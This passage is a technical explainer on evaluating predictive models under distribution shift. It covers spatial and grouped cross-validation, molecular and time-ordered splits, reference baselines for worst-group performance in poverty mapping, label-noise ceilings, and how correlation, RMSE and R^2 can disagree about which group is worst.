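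Ploton and colleagues then tested predictions for one square at a time, after removing all training squares within a given radius of it. The $R^2$ was 0.50 when no squares were removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was some 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km. Larger radii also leave fewer training squares, so this decline is not purely an effect of distance.

A random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The other variables predicted the coordinates to within about 25 km. The full model could therefore infer a square's approximate location and predict the biomass of its neighbors, much as the model in the variance example identifies a group and predicts its mean. The same thing seems to have happened with a published world map of nematode worms. The map had a reported $R^2$ of 0.86 with random folds, and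 Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 from coordinates alone.

Roberts and colleagues recommend blocks at least as wide as the distance over which the model's errors are correlated, but warn that an overfitted model can hide this correlation. This happened in the forest data, where the errors from the random folds showed no spatial pattern, so an evaluator who used them to set the block size would have concluded that no blocks were needed. It is safer to base the block size on the correlation of the target itself.

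Roberts and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true error, to test whether higher error estimates were more accurate. They generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and trained random forests to predict a species' abundance. Each model's true error was its average error on the other 99 landscapes. Random folds gave estimates that were much too low, while blocks and buffers came closer. A buffer of about 10 cells, the distance over which the errors were correlated, was enough. Blocks had to be considerably wider, presumably because test cells near the edge of a block still have close neighbors in the training set.

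A group can also be a single individual. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues modeled which places 43 elk in Canada preferred, using positions from satellite collars. The model seemed outstanding when each elk contributed positions to every fold. When all of an elk's positions were in one fold, the scores were lower and varied much more between folds. Including a separate term for each elk in the model did not correct the random split's inflated scores. Also preventing home ranges from overlapping between folds caused no further drop, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit. Other evaluators can check whether a coarser grouping lowers the score further, in which case their groups are probably too small.

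The split can also change which model is selected. Roberts and colleagues simulated the body mass of 50 related species and chose among eight regression formulas of increasing complexity. With random folds, they chose the correct formula in fewer than one in five simulations and more often chose one that was too complex. They did clearly better with folds made from branches of the family tree.

### Molecules: new structures and new property values

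Collections of chemical compounds contain many similar molecules, because chemists often make a series by varying one part of a common core. A random split puts members of the same series in both the training and test sets. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core, or scaffold, in the same set, so the score estimates the error on molecules with new cores. A cluster split groups molecules by some other measure of similarity and keeps each group in one set. MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of prediction tasks, offers random, scaffold and time-ordered splits.

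A model used to search for exceptional molecules also has to predict values outside the range it has seen. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tests this by splitting on the target instead of the structure. It estimates how common each property value is, holds out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly at the two extremes, and draws a second test set at random from the rest. A high error on the rare-value set shows that a model cannot extrapolate to extreme values, but not how it would do on a new scaffold with ordinary values.

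One study trained 15 models on ten molecular properties calculated from quantum mechanics. Even the best model had an average error about three times as high on molecules with rare values as on the random test set. Many of the weaker models distinguished extreme molecules from the rest but still predicted values within the training range for them. Measurement noise can inflate errors in extreme target bins, but calculated targets have none, so it cannot explain much of this gap.

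The ranking of models also changed. On the random test set, Geoformer had the lowest error on three of the ten properties, more than any other model, but on the rare values GotenNet was best on seven of the ten. For molecular density, models that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds had a lower average RMSE than models that use its three-dimensional shape on the random test set (0.0092 versus 0.0121), but a higher one on the rare values (0.0551 versus 0.0247).

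Pretraining three language models on large collections of molecules written as text reduced their average RMSE on the random test set by 12% to 35%, but had a negligible effect on the rare values. Testing only on a random split would again have hidden that pretraining offers little to a search for record-breaking molecules.

Pretraining can also undermine a split. In a separate experiment, Antoniuk and colleagues pretrained a model on one property of all the molecules, including those later used for testing, and then trained it on another property. When the two properties were strongly correlated, the error on rare values fell in every case. The test molecules were no longer entirely new to the model, because it had already learned a closely related property of them. Evaluators using a grouped split should therefore check whether the pretraining data includes the test groups.

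Tuning on the test data has a similar effect. Antoniuk and colleagues reduced one model's error on rare densities by 60% when they chose its settings using the test molecules. This is the most that tuning could achieve. To measure the gain in practice, an evaluator would have to choose the settings using a separate set of molecules with rare densities.

### Data that change over time

Many business datasets record events over months or years, but the public versions often lack dates. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. They excluded those with quality problems and found 53 that might change over time, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. They assembled eight datasets with dates, five of them for regression: house prices, restaurant cooking times, delivery times, travel times and temperature.

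To measure the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-ordered splits of each dataset, moving a window forward through the data, and three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test examples. They trained four kinds of model 15 times on each split. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, clearly outperformed neural networks on the random splits of several datasets, but its lead shrank on the time-ordered splits. They suggest that tree models may exploit information that leaks between examples from the same period. If sales from the same week are in both training and test data, a model can learn that week's price level, which it could not do when predicting next month's prices.

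On the later data, scores also varied more between training runs, most noticeably for house prices and delivery times, so a single run could rank two models wrongly. An evaluator using random splits would underestimate both this risk and the error.

In follow-up work, "random split" can instead mean that the data from before the test period are divided at random into training and validation sets. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, always test on later data, as Rubachev and colleagues do, and vary only how the earlier data are divided. Dividing them at random gave better test results than reserving the most recent part for validation, and it changed the ranking of the models. Methods that look up similar training examples gained the most.

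This is partly because a time-ordered validation set removes from training the examples closest in time to the test set. Random division was unstable, however, and Cai and Ye propose a time-based division that does about as well with less variation. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) uses their random divisions and averages over three, with 15 training runs each. None of this supports testing on a random sample. Comparing results on TabReD requires checking which part of the data each paper divided at random.

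An evaluator can combine a time-ordered split with a grouped one. For example, a chain of shops may want to predict next year's sales both for its existing shops and for shops that have not opened yet. Testing predictions for existing shops requires later data from shops in the training set, while testing predictions for new shops requires later data from shops left out of training. The gap between the training and test periods should match the delay before data arrives in real use. If sales figures take two months to arrive, a test that starts the day after the training period is too easy.

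The main results of these forest, molecule and business studies are averages over all test examples, so they do not show whether performance fell more for the worst group than for the others when the split changed. For PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues took the worse of the urban and rural scores and compared it between seen and unseen countries. Elsewhere, evaluators can usually make this comparison without extra training by scoring each group separately under both splits.

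### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ploton and colleagues concluded that random cross-validation is inherently invalid for maps, because neighboring locations are not independent. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, disagree. They define the accuracy of a map as its error over all $N$ cells of the area it covers,

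$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2}.$$

This is a fixed quantity, and the evaluator can estimate it by taking new measurements at randomly chosen locations. In such a probability sample, every cell has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This allows an unbiased estimate and a valid confidence interval, however similar neighboring cells are. Some test locations will be next to training locations, but so are some of the cells on the map, and the sample includes them in the right proportion.

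The methods can give different error estimates for the same map. Suppose 90% of the map's cells are close to training points and have an MSE of 1, and the other 10% are far away and have an MSE of 4. The MSE of the whole map is 1.3, and a probability sample would give this value on average. If the training points are clustered, random folds test only locations with close neighbors and give about 1. A spatial split that tests only distant locations gives about 4.

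Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training locations, fitted a random forest with 28 input variables and compared each estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the locations.

Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the training locations were spread regularly or at random, but underestimated the error when the locations were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases, the buffer method severely. Its radius was 350 km on a map of 928 by 1,642 km, so a buffer around a location in the middle covered about a quarter of the map. Part of the overestimate probably came from training on so much less data.

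These results differ from those of the simulation by Roberts and colleagues, in which blocks gave the better estimates, because the two experiments define the true error differently. Roberts and colleagues measured it on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the map from which the training data came. Blocks can therefore estimate the error on new landscapes well but overestimate it on the original map.

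Later work treats the two purposes as ends of a scale. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with four sets of training locations: random, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one they wanted to map. They recommend choosing folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the map's cells are. For each cell, the evaluator measures the distance to the nearest training point. For each held-out point, the evaluator measures the distance to the nearest point in the other folds. If $F_{\text{map}}(r)$ and $F_{\text{CV}}(r)$ are the shares of these distances that are at most $r$, the mismatch is

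$$W = \int_0^\infty \big|F_{\text{map}}(r) - F_{\text{CV}}(r)\big|\,dr.$$

When both sets contain the same number of distances, $W$ is the average absolute difference between them after sorting each set and pairing the values in order. Suppose four cells of a map are 2, 10, 40 and 80 km from the nearest training point. Random folds might give distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, so $W$ is 30.5 km. Large blocks might give 90, 100, 110 and 120 km, so $W$ is 72 km. Folds with distances of 3, 12, 35 and 70 km have a $W$ of 4.5 km and test the model under conditions much like those on the map.

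In the experiment, matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three sets of locations. Random folds underestimated the error for all but the randomly spread locations. When the map covered a different region, even the matched and spatial folds underestimated the error, because no division of the training data could reproduce conditions that were absent from it. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore suggest restricting both the map and its reported accuracy to places whose input values resemble those tested in cross-validation. This improved the estimates, but it provides no accuracy estimate for the excluded places.

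All sides now accept that a probability sample is the best way to estimate a map's overall accuracy, but collecting one is often impractical because measuring biomass at random points in a rainforest is expensive. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that several mapping studies have cited Wadoux and colleagues to justify random folds. That justification fails if the training data are clustered, as they often are in databases that combine many field studies.

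Even a probability sample can contain too few locations from a small region for worst-group evaluation. If an evaluator draws 500 locations at random, a region that covers 2% of the map will have about ten. Drawing a fixed number from each region solves this, and the evaluator can still compute the overall error by weighting each region's error by its area. In the example above, the evaluator would report both the map's MSE of 1.3 and the MSE of 4 in the distant part.

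### When a random split is right

A random split is right when the model will predict new examples from the same groups and period as its training data, and when the test examples are about as similar to the training examples as the new ones will be. For maps, Linnenbrink and colleagues consider random folds suitable if the training points are spread randomly or regularly over the whole area. Roberts and colleagues also accept random folds for predictions about the same individuals, places and times as in the training data.

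Predicting age from faces can meet these conditions if the users come from the same population as the people in the training data. All ethnic groups are then known, and the only grouping needed is to keep each person's photographs on the same side of the split. The evaluator should also sample the test set separately from each ethnic group, so that the smallest group has enough faces for a usable score.

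Even when the groups are known, a random split is unreliable if the examples within a group are nearly identical. A webcam may take several pictures of the same sky within an hour, and a random split would put some in training and others in the test set. To estimate the error for the same webcam on another day, the evaluator should hold out whole days for each webcam.

An agency that uses one model for countries with and without a survey needs both a random split and a grouped split by country, and it should publish the two worst-group scores separately.

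## Separating the cost of the shift from the difficulty of the group

An evaluator needs a reference score from a run without the shift to tell whether a low worst-group score comes from the shift or from a group that is hard to predict. Suppose the worst-group correlation of 0.45 in PovertyMap-WILDS did not rise when the model had training data from the test villages' own countries. Better methods for handling shifts would then not improve predictions for that group, and an agency would do better to buy sharper images or survey more households.

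Koh and colleagues argue that the reference run should use the same test distribution as the shifted run. Many evaluators instead compare the test score with the score on held-out examples from the training groups. That comparison changes both whether the model has trained on the groups and which groups it has to predict. Suppose a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is tested on North American fields. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and the score would be lower there even if the model had trained on North American photographs.

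### Five reference settings

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain a reference score. All of them use ordinary training (ERM).

| Setting | Training data | Test data | Controls for the difficulty of the test data? | Labeled data needed from the test groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New examples from the test distribution | Official test set | Yes | As many as in the whole training set, plus a test set |
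| Mixed-to-test | A mixture of both distributions, with the total size unchanged | Examples from the test distribution | Yes | Enough to replace part of the training set, plus a test set |
| Train-to-train | Official training set | Held-out examples from the training distribution | No | None |
| Average | Official training set | All groups together, instead of the worst one | No | None beyond the usual test set |
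| Random split | A random sample of all the data, with the size unchanged | Another random sample of all the data | No | The usual test set, reshuffled |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but none of the ten WILDS datasets has enough test data for it. Mixed-to-test is a practical substitute, but its model has to fit both distributions, so the reference score may be slightly too low and the estimated performance drop caused by the shift too small.

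Train-to-train is reasonable when the data contain many groups and the test groups were assigned at random. Koh and colleagues use it for photographs from hundreds of wildlife cameras, where those from the test cameras should be about as difficult as those from the training cameras.

The average setting attributes any difference in difficulty between groups to the shift, along with some chance variation. In a dataset of product reviews, a model predicted star ratings with an accuracy of 71.9% on average and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. If the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so chance can explain 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap.

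The estimated effect of a shift can depend considerably on the comparison used to measure it. Koh and colleagues trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from before 2013. Its accuracy in the worst region was 58.3% on other images from that period and 32.3% on images from 2016 onward, a drop of 26 points. A model trained on images from both periods reached 48.6% on the later images, so by this comparison the shift lowered accuracy by 16.3 points.

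The worst scores in this comparison do not all come from the same region. Africa had the lowest accuracy on the later images, but its 69.1% on the early ones was among the highest of the five regions. An evaluator should therefore track each group's score across all the runs as well as comparing the worst scores.

### What the shift costs in PovertyMap

For PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues ran both the train-to-train and mixed-to-test comparisons. The mixed training set has the same number of images as the official one but draws them from all countries, so it has fewer images per country.

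| Training images | Test villages | Overall r | Rural r | Urban r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | In the training countries | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Official | In the test countries | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Mixed | In the training countries | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mixed | In the test countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With official training, the overall correlation falls only from 0.82 to 0.78 between seen and unseen countries, while the worst urban or rural correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.45. (The 0.45 is slightly below the rural 0.46 because Koh and colleagues take the lower score in each fold before averaging, and in at least one fold the urban score was probably the lower one.)

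In the test countries, mixed training raises the rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60. By this measure, the country shift lowers the correlation by 0.14 in rural villages, 0.06 in urban ones and 0.05 overall. It also accounts for most of the gap between the two groups, which shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05 with mixed training. Even after training on every country, the rural correlation is still 0.40 below a perfect 1. That shortfall is almost three times the drop from the shift, although the division is rough because correlations do not add up the way errors do.

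The test countries are no harder than the others, since the mixed model does about equally well on both. The train-to-train comparison therefore gives a similar result, a drop of 0.11 in rural performance.

Koh and colleagues divided the villages within each country at random, so some of the 0.14 may come from memorizing the wealth of villages near the test villages rather than from a different relation between images and wealth. They consider this legitimate, because an agency with survey data from a country could use it in the same way. The mixed runs also use smaller test sets, and the rural scores vary between folds with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. Much of that variation affects both runs alike, because some countries are harder than others, so an evaluator should compute the difference within each fold before averaging.

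A reference score applies only to the model it was measured on. Crasto and Rolf's later model scored 0.57 in the worse group without any data from the test countries. This is close to the mixed score of 0.60, but that score came from an earlier model, and mixed training might raise the newer model's score too.

Urban areas can also be the harder group. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) trained a separate model for each of ten countries and tested it on other places in the same country, so there was no country shift. The rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was higher in rural than in urban areas in seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. In every country, the correlation within at least one of the two groups was at least 0.09 lower than in the country as a whole. Ranking places by wealth within a group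 is therefore difficult even without a shift, but which group is harder depends on the country and probably on the images and the model.

### Noise ceilings

Part of the remaining 0.40 is out of reach for any model, because the survey's wealth index is itself an estimate. Let the recorded value be $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the village's true wealth and $e$ is noise. The reliability of $y$ is the share of its variance that comes from true wealth, $\rho = \operatorname{Var}(t)/\operatorname{Var}(y)$. If the noise is independent of both true wealth and the predictions, it does not change their covariance but does increase the variance of $y$. Therefore

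$$\operatorname{corr}(f(x), y) = \operatorname{corr}(f(x), t)\,\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}.$$

If the wealth measurements have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with them at 0.8. A model whose predictions correlate with true wealth at 0.75 would have a measured correlation of 0.60.

Two groups with equally noisy labels can still have different ceilings. Suppose the noise variance is 0.2 in both urban and rural villages, while true wealth has a variance of 0.8 among urban villages and 0.3 among rural ones. The reliabilities are then 0.8 and 0.6, so the ceilings are 0.89 and 0.77. If these invented figures applied to the mixed PovertyMap model, dividing each score by its ceiling would give 0.73 for urban villages and 0.77 for rural ones, reversing their ranking. Unequal noise is also a problem in training, because a method that concentrates on the group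 with the largest loss may choose the one with the noisiest labels.

An evaluator who has the household records can estimate part of the noise directly:

1. Divide the surveyed households of each village into two random halves and compute the mean wealth of each half.
2. Within each group, compute the correlation $r_h$ between the two means across villages.
3. Estimate the reliability of the full village mean as $2r_h/(1+r_h)$, and take its square root for the ceiling.

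If $r_h$ is 0.8, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. These figures account only for the noise from interviewing a sample of households. Mistakes that affect a whole village, such as a faulty translation of a question, raise the agreement between the halves and go unnoticed.

For PovertyMap, the sampling noise is probably modest. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez et al., 2020), the source of the underlying data, reports an average of about 26 surveyed households per village. It also compares the survey with independent census data from eight countries. At the district level, the survey's wealth index was only slightly more correlated with the census than the model's predictions were, which suggests that some of the apparent prediction error is error in the survey. But averaging villages within a district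 cancels much of the noise, so this check is weak evidence about single villages.

### Displaced coordinates

To protect the people interviewed, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the source of the wealth data, move each village's published location by up to 2 km in urban areas and up to 10 km in rural ones. The model's input is therefore often an image centered on the wrong place, which limits its accuracy much as a noisy label would.

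The usual displacement is well below the 10 km limit. As Pettersson and Daoud (2025) explain in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, the procedure moves each location in a random direction by a random distance. For urban locations, the distance is uniform between 0 and 2 km. For rural ones, it is uniform between 0 and 5 km in 99% of cases and between 0 and 10 km in the other 1%. The average displacement is 1 km for urban locations and about 2.5 km for rural ones.

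That difference matters because the PovertyMap images are only 6.72 km wide. Under this rule, about one in four rural villages has its true center outside its own image, while every urban center lies inside. (This calculation ignores the condition, noted in *Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022), that the displacement may not cross certain administrative boundaries.) The ceiling is therefore probably lower for rural villages, by an amount that depends on how similar neighboring places are.

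Yeh and colleagues estimated the effect of displacement for all villages together. They displaced the training locations further, measured how much the model's performance fell, and extrapolated back to no displacement. They estimated that displacement lowers $r^2$ by 0.07, from about 0.77 without it to the reported 0.70. Performance fell much less when the test locations had no extra displacement, which suggests that the model is better than its measured score. The estimate relies on extrapolation and does not separate urban from rural villages, so it cannot show how much of the rural shortfall comes from displacement, but repeating the experiment within each group would show this.

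Pettersson and Daoud tried to model the displacement during training by spreading each village's wealth label over the known settlements where the village might really be, weighted by probability, but $R^2$ on held-out surveys fell from 0.546 to 0.465. They suggest that their list of settlements was incomplete and that the weights should have favored populous places. The weights also treat all settlements within 2 km (or 5 km) as equally likely, although a uniform random distance makes a location 1 km away four times as likely as one 4 km away. This result is therefore weak evidence that displacement does little harm.

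A wider image is a simpler remedy. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) uses a window about 4.8 km wide for urban villages and 9.6 km for rural ones, so that it covers the true location. However, a rural window then contains more land unrelated to the village. For evaluation, *A High Resolution Urban and Rural Settlement Map of Africa* (2024) draws 20 possible true locations for each surveyed place and pools the resulting scores. An evaluator of a wealth model could do the same for each group to see how strongly the group's score depends on the unknown locations.

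### Changed inputs or a changed relation

The mixed run shows that the country shift lowers performance by 0.14 in rural villages, but not how much of that is due to covariate shift (changed inputs) and how much to conditional shift (a changed relation between inputs and outcome). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides an increase in average loss between these two causes. The method works for squared or absolute error but not for a correlation.

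Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on examples with input $x$ in each. The two losses can only be compared for inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only where both densities are. The increase in loss is then

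$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

Suppose the only input is a village's most common type of roof.

| Roof | Share in training country | Share in test country | Share in $S$ | MSE in training country | MSE in test country |
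|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Metal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Concrete | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 6 |

The MSE rises from 1.4 to 3.7. Of this increase of 2.3, 0.1 comes from familiar inputs that are harder to predict, 1.0 from a change in how the inputs relate to wealth (metal roofs indicate a different level of wealth), and 1.2 from unfamiliar inputs, mainly concrete roofs.

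With real inputs the densities are unknown, but a classifier can replace them:

1. Take labeled examples from both distributions that played no part in training the model, and compute the loss on each.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the input which distribution an example came from. If one set is larger, correct the predicted probabilities for that.
3. Weight each example from $P$ by the probability that it came from $Q$, and each example from $Q$ by the probability that it came from $P$. Examples that the classifier confidently places get little weight.
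4. Compute the two weighted average losses, which estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$, and take the differences. Resampling the data gives confidence intervals.

This needs some labeled test examples, but far fewer than training a new model would. An evaluator can keep the group's difficulty out of the comparison by using rural villages in the training countries as $P$ and rural villages in the test countries as $Q$.

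Each result suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues show this by predicting employment from census data with shifts of known cause. When the training data overrepresented young people, familiar but harder inputs accounted for much more of the drop in performance than when it contained nobody over 25. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. With nobody over 25 in the training data, most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs, and adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

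Reweighting helps little when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia without education as an input, and it was 61% accurate in Maryland. Using the method, they attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation, because people with the same recorded features had different levels of education in the two states. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training data from there. If no such variable is available, the remaining option is to collect labels in the new place.

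Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so Cai and colleagues used features from a network's last hidden layer when they examined land-use classifiers. One method, DANN, trains a network so that its features look alike in the training and test data. It reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the loss from a changed relation between features and target grew, and the method was no better than ERM overall. Measuring only the similarity of the features would have made DANN look successful.

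Changes in the relation between inputs and label seem to cause most of the accuracy loss in tables of social and traffic data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the WhyShift benchmark and applied the method to 169 pairs of training and test distributions in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A changed relation accounted for most of the drop in over 80% of the pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%), and for 89% of the drop when an income model was moved from California to Puerto Rico. All the tasks are classification. Liu and colleagues expect fewer changed relations in image data, because people usually assign the labels by looking at the image. That reasoning doesn't fit poverty maps, where the label comes from a household survey and the image may lack information that the survey has.

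Liu and colleagues also look for the inputs where the relation changed most. They fit one model to each distribution, weighting both toward the shared inputs, and use a small decision tree to find where the models disagree. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation changed most for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. An agency with a limited survey budget could use the same procedure to decide which kinds of villages to visit first.

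Noise can also produce a large "changed relation" term. If the test country's survey is less accurate, $R_Q$ exceeds $R_P$ even where roofs and wealth are related exactly as before, and more training data will not remove the difference. A relative version of the regret described earlier helps account for this noise. Liu and colleagues divide the model's loss on the test distribution by the lowest loss that a model of the same type can reach there, and subtract 1. Computing this requires something close to a test-to-test run. In the earlier example of two groups with MSEs of 4 (all noise) and 3.25, the relative regrets are 0 and 2.25, so better training can help only the group with the lower error.

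## Choosing the score: correlation, error and explained variance

Koh and colleagues score models by correlation, while Xu and colleagues use MAE. Their worst-group results therefore describe different kinds of failure, and a model's worst group by correlation may not be its worst group by MAE.

### Four scores within one group

Let a group have $n$ test examples with targets $y_i$ and predictions $p_i$. Write $\bar y$ and $\bar p$ for their means, and $s_y$ and $s_p$ for their standard deviations (dividing by $n$). The two error scores are

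$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2},$$

and the other two are

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(y_i - \bar y)}{s_p\, s_y}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_y^2}.$$

MAE and RMSE have the units of the target, such as years or degrees. Neither depends on the direction of the errors, so a model whose predictions are always two years too high gets the same score as one whose predictions are two years too high for half the faces and two years too low for the rest. They also don't account for how much the target varies within the group. An RMSE of 3 °C is poor for a webcam whose temperatures span 5 °C and good for one whose temperatures span 50 °C.

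RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, so the choice between them can alone change which group is worst. Suppose one group has ten errors of 2, and another has nine errors of 1 and one of 8. The first group is worse by MAE (2 versus 1.7), but the second is worse by RMSE (2.7 versus 2).

$R^2$, the explained variance, is 0 for a model that does only as well as always predicting the group's own mean, and it has no lower limit. Pearson $r$ measures how closely the predictions and true values follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. The predictions $p$ and $3p + 10$ therefore have the same $r$, although at most one can be accurate.

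### What the correlation leaves out

The MSE formula shows how much $r$ omits. Split each error into the difference between the two means and the rest:

$$p_i - y_i = (\bar p - \bar y) + \big[(p_i - \bar p) - (y_i - \bar y)\big].$$

Then square both sides and average over the group. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The square of the bracket averages to $s_p^2 + s_y^2$ minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is $r\,s_p\,s_y$. Therefore

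$$\text{MSE} = (\bar p - \bar y)^2 + s_p^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_p\,s_y.$$

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) rearranges this into three parts,

$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar p - \bar y)^2}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{(s_p - s_y)^2}_{\text{wrong scale}} + \underbrace{2\,s_p\,s_y\,(1 - r)}_{\text{imperfect correlation}}.$$

The first two parts can be arbitrarily large while $r$ is exactly 1.

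Dividing by $s_y^2$ gives the relation between the two scores that readers most often confuse:

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_p}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar p - \bar y}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

$R^2$ cannot exceed $r^2$. The two are equal only if the predictions and targets have the same mean and the predictions' standard deviation is $r$ times that of the targets. Some papers report the squared correlation as the variance a model explains, so a reader should check the definition before comparing figures.

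The gap between $r^2$ and $R^2$ is sometimes large. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (2025) reports both $r$ and $R^2$ for a model based on nighttime lights. In Cambodia, $r$ is 0.67 and $R^2$ is 0.43, close to the squared correlation of 0.44. In Bangladesh, $r$ is 0.63, but $R^2$ is only 0.30, compared with a squared correlation of 0.40. The model seems to work about equally well in both countries if judged by $r$ alone.

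Aiken and colleagues trained and tested models within single countries, and in all ten countries $R^2$ was within 0.03 of the squared correlation. A model tested on countries absent from its training data is more likely to have an offset, because it could not learn their average level of wealth.

$R^2$ combines all three faults without distinguishing them. *Evaluating Catchment Models as Multiple Working Hypotheses* (2020) demonstrates this with river-flow data, where hydrologists call the score Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The study added one kind of error at a time and found that a score of 0.80 could reflect a large bias, a medium error in variability or a small error in correlation. Similarly, under the formula above, an $R^2$ of 0.8 can come from an offset of $0.45\,s_y$ in otherwise perfect predictions, from perfectly correlated predictions that vary 45% too much, or from an $r$ of 0.9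 with the right mean and spread. A few labeled examples from the group are enough to correct the first two faults by shifting or rescaling the predictions, but the third requires a better model or better inputs.

Hydrologists also combine the three faults in the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) examines:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{\bar p}{\bar y}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{s_p}{s_y}\right)^2 + (1 - r)^2}.$$

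This works for river flow, whose mean is well above zero, but not for a wealth index centered near zero. If a group's mean wealth is 0.02 and the mean prediction is 0.10, the offset is tiny, but the first term is 16 and the score cannot exceed −3. For such targets, it is better to report the offset, the ratio $s_p/s_y$ and $r$ separately for each group.

### How the score changes which group is worst

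Consider two invented groups:

| Group | $s_y$ | $s_p$ | Offset | $r$ | $R^2$ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.19 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

For group A, the MSE is $1 + 0.81 + 1 - 2(0.9)(0.9)(1) = 1.19$. Group B has the lowest $r$, while group A has the highest RMSE and the lowest $R^2$. A method that raised B's correlation would improve the worst-group $r$ but not the worst-group RMSE, and a method that removed A's offset would improve the worst-group RMSE but not the worst-group $r$.

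Without its offset, group A would have an RMSE of 0.44, almost the same as B's, but its correlation would still be 0.9 against 0.5. The remaining difference in $r$ is due to the targets, which vary half as much in B. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the target equals the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction and has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

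$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{s_y^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ is 0.87 in a group with $s_y = 1$ but 0.55 in a more homogeneous group with $s_y = 0.6$, even though the RMSE is 0.5 in both. $R^2$ has the same weakness, falling from 0.75 to 0.31.

In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, a sensor's blood oxygen readings correlated poorly with those of a reference device, but at rest they averaged only 0.6 percentage points lower. Oxygen saturation hardly varied among the people tested, so even modest errors were large relative to the differences between readings.

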